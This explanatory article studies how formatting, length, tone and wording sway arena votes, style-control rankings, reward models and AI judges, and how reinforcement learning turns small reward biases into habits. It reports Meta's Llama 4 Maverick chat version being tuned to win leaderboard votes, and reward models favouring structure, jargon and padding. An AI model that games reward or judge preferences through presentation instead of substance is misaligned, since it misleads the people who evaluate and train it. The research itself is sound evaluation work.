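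OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance. Guo and Wolfe counted an answer as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. They also checked the notes against people's judgements of sample answers.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
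| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The conversations include tests of the style provisions, but these overall rates combine style with safety, honesty and everything else in the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate rate for style in their discussion of the results. The test has fewer than three conversations per provision on average, so it would also be a weak guide to any one formatting rule. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how often each situation arises in real use. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, so it could have favoured its own answers.

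Even a precise style score would show only whether a model did what OpenAI wanted, not how it learned to do so. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out exact training methods. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models, so a mismatch may only mean that training hasn't caught up. Training can also accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with the document, and OpenAI says it treats such conflicts as serious bugs.

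A change to style can affect other behaviour. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI didn't explain how the two were connected.

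## What wins votes in public model comparisons

Votes on public comparison sites, known as arenas, show which answers users prefer. Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win, but they may also be better in other ways, so it is hard to tell how many of their votes are due to style.

### How votes become a ranking

LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites, in 2023. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the site's design, explains that visitors can type any prompt they like. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. Visitors then vote for one, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can decide. The designers asked for comparisons rather than scores because it is hard to get so many people to use the same grading scale.

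Each vote involves only two models, so the site needs a way to combine the votes into one ranking. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as reward models do, but gives each AI model a single score, its strength, instead of scoring each answer:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength A − strength B)

A standard technique called logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, plus a record of which side won. Because one set of strengths has to fit every vote, a win against a strong model raises a model's strength more than a win against a weak one. Arenas usually rescale the strengths to larger numbers, so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or a win in about 91% of the votes that aren't ties.

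### How style control works

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers usually contain more bold text. A's odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The usual formula takes the natural logarithm of those odds, which puts A's strength about 0.41 above B's. Some of that lead might be due to the bold text.

Style control adds a term for it:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength A − strength B + γ × style difference)

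In each vote, the style difference is positive if A's answer has more bold text and negative if B's does. Analysts rescale it so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary from vote to vote. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the same for every model, and the regression estimates it from the same votes as the models' strengths.

If the bold-text coefficient γ is 0.17, one extra unit of bold text multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.17, or about 1.19. If model A's answers typically have one more unit than model B's, bold text accounts for 0.17 of A's 0.41 lead in log-odds, which leaves 0.24. The adjusted ranking would then predict that A beats B in 56% of votes when both use the same amount of bold text, compared with 60% before the adjustment.

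The regression can separate the effect of bold text from a model's strength only because each model's use of bold varies between answers. If A beats B less often when it uses less bold text than usual, γ comes out positive. If every model always used the same amount, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether A was a strong model whose bold text made no difference or a weaker one whose bold text won votes.

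A style control can include several features, each with its own γ. LMSYS used four: length in tokens, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The normalized difference is 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

### What Chatbot Arena found

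LMSYS published its first results in August 2024. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emoji and the answer's tone to the analysis. An AI model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The table gives the coefficients from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024, markdown only | 2024, markdown and length | 2025, with emoji and tone added |
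|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.0039 |

Length mattered most by far in LMSYS's 2024 analysis. Its coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two otherwise equal answers, the one that is a standard deviation longer gets about 56% of the votes. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, which corresponds to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, or nearly 53% of the votes, so most of that apparent preference for lists overlapped with a preference for longer answers.

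These adjustments moved some models far up or down the ranking, partly because many models had similar scores. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

Tone had a smaller effect than length. The coefficient was 0.0285 for very positive answers, −0.0258 for neutral ones and −0.0428 for negative ones. Without adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects which models wrote them and how long they were. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Emoji made almost no difference when tone and formatting were held equal.

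Findeis and colleagues studied a wider range of traits in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024. They had an AI model pick which answer showed more of each trait, then calculated the share of conversations in which the voter chose that answer, minus the share in which the voter chose the other one. The difference was 17 percentage points for structured formatting, 16 for length, 11 for factual correctness and 10 for confident statements. Voters were slightly less likely to choose answers that acknowledged their limits or uncertainty (−5 points). The traits overlap, so these figures can't be added up, but they suggest that voters rewarded both accuracy and presentation.

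### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it promoted the model's high rank on LMArena. The version ranked there was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked 2nd, or 5th with style control. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

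LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its policies and released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review.

Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the standard version and had an AI model compare its answers with the experimental version's. The experimental version was wordier in nearly every pair, with a difference of 97 percentage points on their measure. It also used more bold and italic text (96 points) and had a more enthusiastic tone (95 points). The standard version was slightly better at following the format the user requested (14 points).

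The episode shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes, and that style control only partly corrects for this. With style control, the experimental version fell three places but still ranked 27 places above the standard version. Some of the remaining gap may come from the enthusiastic tone, which style control didn't yet adjust for. The experimental version may also have given better answers. But the scores behind the ranks are often very close, as The Decoder points out, so ranks exaggerate such gaps.

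### Votes inside ordinary conversations

People visit an arena to compare models, so their votes may not reflect what they want when they need an answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) collects votes during ordinary use of the company's chat app. The app occasionally offers users a second answer from a rival model and hides both models' names until they choose. The conversation then continues from the answer they chose.

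These users also favoured longer and more formatted answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. These raw figures also reflect any other advantages of the models that write long answers. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

OpenAI's o3 shows how formatting can affect a model's rank regardless of its ability. Scale AI found that o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use markdown through OpenAI's API, and chose not to instruct them to use it. Controlling for markdown alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th, so part of its low rank may have reflected a default that a developer could change with one instruction. But when length and loading time were also controlled for, o3 was 9th again.

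Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that users associated a wait with deeper thinking. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested a similar idea on Compar:IA, the French government's arena, by comparing answers of similar length from the same model that arrived at different speeds because the company running the model was busier at some times than others. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points each time the wait doubled. The results may differ because the two sites have different users, or because slow models give better answers in ways that Scale AI's controls don't capture. Users' apparent preference for certain formatting could also reflect differences in quality that the controls miss.

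### The French study

The most detailed analysis of style and votes also uses data from Compar:IA, which the French Ministry of Culture runs with the state's digital agency. Users enter a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and can continue the conversation before voting. The site then names the models and estimates the environmental impact of their answers, as *compar:IA* (2026) describes.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes and ranked 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers left out ties and measured only the text visible when the user voted. They fitted the regression with each formatting feature alone, then with all five together, then with length and several measures of language added. The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than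 its rival.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Odds are wins divided by losses, so a 19% rise in the odds means a smaller rise in the share of votes. An answer with an even chance has odds of 1, and raising them to 1.19 gives it 1.19/2.19 of the votes, or about 54%. The 11% figure for bold text gives just under 53%. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with every measurement available. On those same votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language, so the smaller set of votes doesn't explain why it is lower.

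The figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, bullets and bold text than a short one, so the figure for a feature tested alone includes some of the others' association with winning. Lists had no clear association with winning beyond what they shared with the other features, but this doesn't show that voters are indifferent to them.

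Bold text had the largest coefficient of any formatting feature in the French study, while length had by far the largest coefficient in Chatbot Arena. The coefficients aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS divided the difference between two answers on each feature by their total and the French study didn't. The voters, languages and models also differed. In both studies, though, the apparent effect of formatting shrank when the analysts took length into account.

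Varied vocabulary had a larger figure than bold text, at +16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, averaged over the answer, so that long answers weren't penalised for repeating common words. The figure stayed positive when they removed function words or words with capital letters. Voters may like varied vocabulary for its style, but it may also be a sign of substance if it means that an answer covers more specific points.

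Much of the raw pattern came from differences between models. The figure for bold text was 29.1% when the researchers ignored which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% when they accounted for it. Models that use a lot of bold text also tend to win for other reasons, which the regression counts as part of each model's strength.

The effect of formatting on votes depended on the task. Bold text had a positive estimated effect in all 14 subject areas large enough to test, but the estimates by task ranged from +39% for advice and +35% for summaries to −12% for translations, the last too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Code blocks helped with coding requests (+13%) but hurt in writing tasks (−6%). This suggests that voters partly judge whether formatting suits the task. The evidence is tentative, because the researchers sorted prompts by keywords, didn't check the results by hand and couldn't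 classify about a third of them.

### Why bold text matters less in longer conversations

About 89% of the French votes came after a single question. In those votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in conversations with two or more questions. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with more bold text would win about 57% of votes after a single question and 52% in longer conversations. After controlling for length and language, the increases in odds were 15.8% and 3.1%. The increase associated with more varied vocabulary differed little between the two groups, at 16.2% and 13.7%.

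Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that signalling could explain the difference. In educational psychology, signals are cues such as headings and bold text that point readers to important material without adding content. After one answer, voters know little about either model, so visible structure may influence them strongly. After several, they have also seen whether each model follows instructions, accepts corrections and remembers what they said, so they learn less from the structure.

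The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and their data allow other explanations. Users who choose to continue may have different questions than those who stop, or may have found the first two answers equally good. The number of questions also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read. Research on signalling in teaching materials doesn't directly support the idea either. The closest studies tested whether signals help people less when they already know the subject, and a large review found no such difference.

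The way the study measured formatting may also have contributed. The researchers combined all of a model's messages up to the vote, so ten extra bold phrases might all be in one answer or be spread over five, where they would be less noticeable. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because length also accumulates over a conversation, yet its figure fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%.

A site could test this hypothesis by randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content the same. If the hypothesis is right, the change should affect votes cast after one question more than votes cast after several.

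### Whether adjusted rankings are more accurate

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The changes were equally large in Compar:IA's public ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, its adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

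The belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model comes from other tests, so it can't validate the method, even if it makes these changes look like improvements. The adjustment also left some odd results, with the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 4th place and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27th.

To test whether style control removes a bias that hides the models' ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks, which are tests of ability with checkable answers. If it removes such a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with the benchmarks better than the raw one. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

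| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench, on a mix of tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath, on advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

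Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the rankings' agreement with all seven benchmarks. The full adjustment lowered it on six and raised it only on Aider Polyglot, a coding test with ten matching models. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the adjusted rankings weren't clearly better or worse.

The Epoch index, the broadest of the benchmarks, had no matching results for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it couldn't be used to check the most striking changes. The seven results also aren't independent, because many models appear in several of them. A test of advanced mathematics is a poor measure of how well a model explains a pension scheme, so a ranking could become a better guide to everyday answers without agreeing more closely with any of these benchmarks.

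### Bias or quality

Formatting may win votes because voters like it for its own sake, in which case style control removes a bias. LMSYS leaned towards this view when it wrote that the adjusted scores would better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", as did Scale AI, which wanted its ranking to reflect capability rather than superficial presentation. Alternatively, clear structure may be part of a good answer or tend to accompany one, in which case style control removes some of the quality that voters were trying to reward.

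The experimental Llama 4 Maverick and the unformatted answers from o3 fit the first reading, because style seems to have changed each model's rank more than its ability would justify. The results for code blocks fit the second, because a code block makes a program easier to read and copy, and voters rewarded it mainly where it was useful. LMSYS itself gave another example that fits the second reading. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and controlling for length would then penalise the model for its reasoning.

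In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers, both groups favoured structured formatting by similar margins. Findeis and colleagues measured the preference at 22 or 23 percentage points among experts and 25 or 26 among non-experts. The gap is consistent with some bias among non-experts, but it is small. Either formatting makes answers better, or expertise offers little protection against its appeal.

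More votes wouldn't settle the question, because the data could look the same under both readings. Suppose a model sometimes refuses to answer. A refusal is usually a short paragraph without bold text, and it usually loses. Across many votes, the model's answers with bold text would win more often than those without, so the regression would give bold text a positive coefficient even if no voter cared about it. Including each model's strength doesn't prevent this, because strength is an average over all of a model's answers, and here the model's good answers are formatted differently from its bad ones.

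An experiment can avoid the problem by changing the presentation and keeping the words the same. Compar:IA ran one, in effect, from March 2026. When a visitor's first prompt matched one that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between having the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored answer all at once. Some texts appeared both ways, as a new answer for one visitor and a stored one for another.

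Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared the votes for 265 texts that appeared gradually in some comparisons and all at once in others. Leaving out ties, the texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the same texts superficial and incorrect more often when they appeared all at once. Presentation can therefore have a large effect on votes, and the reasons voters give don't reliably separate style from substance. However, this experiment was about how the text appeared, and bold text or bullets may have a much smaller effect.

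Arenas have to choose a ranking method, and none is clearly right. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a correction for a tendency to favour the answer on the left in some of its votes. That correction is easy to justify, because an answer's position on the screen can't be part of its quality. Correcting for formatting is a judgement about what the ranking should measure, since formatting can be part of an answer's quality. Arena has not made the same choice for every ranking. In August 2025, it stopped using style control by default in its ranking of models that search the web, because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

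Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which would show how much each model's position depends on the adjustment. They also recommend showing voters identical content with different formatting, as LMSYS had planned to do in 2024. If an answer lost votes when a site removed its bold text, the bold text must have been winning them. Voters might still have been right to prefer the bold version, since bold text can help a reader find the main point.

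## Whether reward models and AI judges prefer formatting for its own sake

Researchers can separate the effect of an answer's formatting from that of its quality by using matched pairs, which are two versions of one answer with the same content but different formatting. Arena votes don't allow this separation. Reward models and AI judges are easy to test this way because they can compare thousands of pairs at little cost.

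### How to make a matched pair

The two bread answers show why it is hard to make a pair that differs only in formatting. A judge that preferred the prose answer might have done so because of its paragraphs or because of its clearer reasoning.

Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and it often changes more than they asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how this can mislead by testing whether a reward model prefers film reviews that start with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel had lowered its score by two points.

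They solved this by rewriting the review twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero. A researcher could test formatting the same way by having a model turn prose into a list and then back into prose, and comparing the list with the second prose version.

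The unwanted changes cancel out only if the rewriter makes them equally when adding a feature and when removing it, which it may not do. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI grader gave simple rewrites an average of 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature but 8.0 when they removed one. If removing a list tends to damage an answer more than adding one does, the list will seem better than it is.

If an explanation is lost when prose is rewritten as a list, it will probably still be missing when the list is rewritten as prose. The two versions then have the same content, as the method requires, but the prose is worse than if it had never been turned into a list. The test therefore compares the formats only on content that has already been cut to fit a list.

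Even so, the method is clearly better than comparing unrelated answers. When Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They argue that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from the simpler method.

### Comparing models' tastes with people's

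In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing too much with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to tone the feature down. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer.

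Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Most were paid online participants, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

The researchers calculated two rates for each feature:

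skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Here N is the number of pairs. For each pair i, mᵢ is 1 if the model chose the exaggerated version and 0 if it didn't, and hᵢ is defined the same way for the majority's choice. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model chose the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share in which the model and the majority disagreed. It is unrelated to user calibration.

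The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. People chose it about equally often, so the high rate alone does not show that the models are biased relative to people. The models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature.

The reward models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs. On both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. They also chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people.

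Human raters therefore largely share the models' preference for lists, but they share much less of the preference for vague or technical wording. Reducing a reward model's preference for jargon makes it better at predicting human judgements, but reducing its preference for lists could make it worse.

The low disagreement on structure doesn't show that the models can distinguish useful lists from unnecessary ones. If a model and a group of people each picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 of the pairs, or about 19%, not much more than the 15% observed. For jargon, random choices at the two observed rates would produce about 49% disagreement. The reward models did no better than that, so their choices gave little or no indication of which technical answers people would like.

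### Problems with the pairs

The structure result has some weaknesses. The researchers told GPT-4o to make each answer "more structured", which could mean clearer headings or a better order as well as a list. Also, the paper's printed prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a printing mistake, but if the researchers did use that prompt, many of the "unstructured" answers may have kept their lists.

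The answers in the vagueness pairs may have differed in layout as well as vagueness. In the paper's example, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". People preferred the specific answer, but the models preferred the vague one. Some of the models' apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for structure.

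People didn't always agree with each other either. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for structure implies that all three voters made the same choice in only about 42% of the pairs with a clear majority. Some of the models' disagreement with the majority therefore reflects how close the votes were.

### The training labels and an attempted repair

All four reward models had learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time.

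These pairs weren't matched, so the structured answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways. But a reward model could learn to give points for structure anyway. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 0.64. If a reward model added 0.64 to the score of every structured answer, it would prefer the structured version in every otherwise equal pair. Its skew would be 100%, even though the labels favoured structure less than two-thirds of the time. Skew measures how consistently a model prefers a feature, but it is a poor guide to how strong that preference is.

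People also favoured structure more in the matched pairs than in the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is easier to notice when it is the only difference between two answers. If so, matched pairs can exaggerate how much formatting matters in ordinary comparisons, where one answer may also be more accurate or complete.

The researchers tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data, meaning examples with one feature changed. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The label stayed the same, so the new pairs taught the reward models that an answer with the feature could still be rejected.

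After this extra training, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.

Miscalibration for structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 pairs, this increase could easily be due to chance, but the new examples also give good reason to expect it. They always put the list in the losing answer, which lowered the models' preference for lists when it had already been about the same as people's. This kind of repair works best for features that are nearly always bad. A list is good for some questions and bad for others, so a reward model would need examples of both.

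### Identical content in markdown and prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested AI judges on formatting more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in both markdown and plain prose, with the same content. Five judges compared each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer couldn't affect the result. They could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict for every pair.

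The table gives each judge's bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. A score of 1 means the judge always chose markdown, and a negative score means it chose prose more often.

| Judge | All questions | Maths | Facts | Coding | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
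| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown, and for most of them the preference was weakest in creative writing. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage, since headings and code blocks help more in a technical answer than in a story. But Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every comparison on maths and facts, which is hard to explain by readability alone, because some of those answers must have been about as easy to read in prose.

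Soumik and a volunteer also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. GPT-4o chose it in 53%. Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased, since people don't share their preference.

This seems to contradict the finding that people like structure about as much as reward models do. But Soumik's comparison had only two human judges. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues had far more participants, but the structured answers in their study may have been better organised as well as differently formatted. The two results would be consistent if people value good organisation but care much less about markdown itself.

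Another difference is that people saw rendered headings and bold text, while an AI judge normally receives the hash marks and asterisks as part of the text. The judge probably learned from training data that text with these marks tends to be good, since its preference can't come from the page being easier to scan.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Claude Sonnet 4's bias score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik therefore recommends converting answers to the same format before an AI judge compares them. That would be fair to models that write in prose, but it would also hide any real benefit of good formatting.

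### When the better-looking answer is wrong

A preference for markdown does less harm if it only breaks ties than if it leads a judge to choose a wrong answer because it looks better. Wu and Aji gave an early warning of this in 2023, when they tested judges on deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for a separate rating of each quality, such as accuracy, made the AI judges better at noticing factual errors but did not significantly help crowd workers.

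More recent judges do much better, at least when an answer is plainly right or wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 500 maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. A language model rewrote the incorrect solution with typeset equations, step headings and labels, and reduced the correct one to plain text. The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct solution. In one version, the prompt warned the judge about formatting. In another, the judge checked its first verdict for formatting bias and decided again.

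| Judge | No warning | Warned about formatting | After reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

Even without help, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong solution only 12 times in 500. The warning made almost no difference, adding two to four errors per judge. The review helped, especially for Gemma 4, which made 22 fewer errors.

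Formatting also misled the models much less than false authority did. In another test of general knowledge, the wrong answer came with invented citations and the right one had none. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 only 51.0%. The questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the tests is large.

The maths test can't show how many of the errors were due to formatting, because Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did when both solutions were in plain text. Some of the errors may have been mistakes in maths. The test also can't detect overcorrection, because the formatted solution was always wrong. A judge that rejected every formatted solution would score 100% without checking the maths.

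RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has the comparisons needed to avoid both problems. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it includes a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed markdown version of every right and wrong answer. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the right answer has the richer style in three, and the wrong answer has it in the other three. If a reward model does well when the styles match but badly when the wrong answer is more detailed or formatted, style is skewing its scores. If it does badly in both cases, it is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

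Most everyday questions, such as how to word an apology or plan a holiday, don't have a single right answer. An AI judge then has less substance to assess, and style may count for more. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers some of these cases with a test built from arena votes in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer.

These results suggest that AI judges' preference for formatting matters most when two answers are nearly equal in quality. That makes it a minor problem for grading maths but a more serious one for training, where a reward model often chooses among several acceptable answers from the same assistant.

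### Length and wording

Researchers noticed AI judges' preference for length before most of these tests existed. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the benchmark was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 50% against its own answers. Telling it to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

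The researchers corrected the scores with a formula like the one LMSYS later used for style control, but with length as the only style feature and an extra term for each prompt's difficulty. The length term levels off for very large differences in length, because a few hundred extra words matter less when an answer is already much longer. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

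The correction narrowed the range for the baseline model to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge had overvalued length more than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Those voters also favoured longer answers, so agreeing with them doesn't show that the correction removed every undeserved advantage. Like style control, the correction can also penalise useful length.

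By October 2026, the problem had partly reversed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five recent judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer and had a model pad the clearer one with unnecessary words. All five judges switched away from the padded answer often enough for the researchers to call it a bias, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding.

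It's debatable whether this is a bias, because the better answer's main advantage was its clarity, and padding may have removed it. The same doubt applies to the study's test of tone, in which rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful also changed the recent judges' verdicts. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so a few may have made the answer itself worse. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test headings or lists, so their results don't show whether the newest judges have also stopped preferring markdown.

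Reward models can favour particular phrases as well. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied "rather than", which is related to the "not X but Y" pattern. They took sentences from research papers and had four reward models score each one with and without its "rather than" clause. Deleting the clause also shortens the sentence, so they added a third version that replaced the clause with a different one of the same length. They report that reward models favour the construction, and so do the raters behind public preference datasets. The replacement clause says something different, so the design can't hold the content completely constant.

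## How training turns a small preference into a habit

Raters may like lists only slightly more than prose, yet an assistant that learns from their choices may use lists almost every time. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely rather than copying the proportions in the raters' choices. Adding a list is often an easier way to raise a score than improving the content.

### Why a small bonus has a large effect

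The objective of reinforcement learning, the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, has a known solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use to analyse training. If training continued until no further improvement was possible, the probability of each answer to a prompt would be:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

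The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose the reward is a score for content plus a bonus b for using a list, and that content quality is unrelated to format. The content scores then affect answers with and without lists equally, and they cancel out when one group is divided by the other. Only the bonus remains:

new odds of a list = starting odds × e^(b / β)

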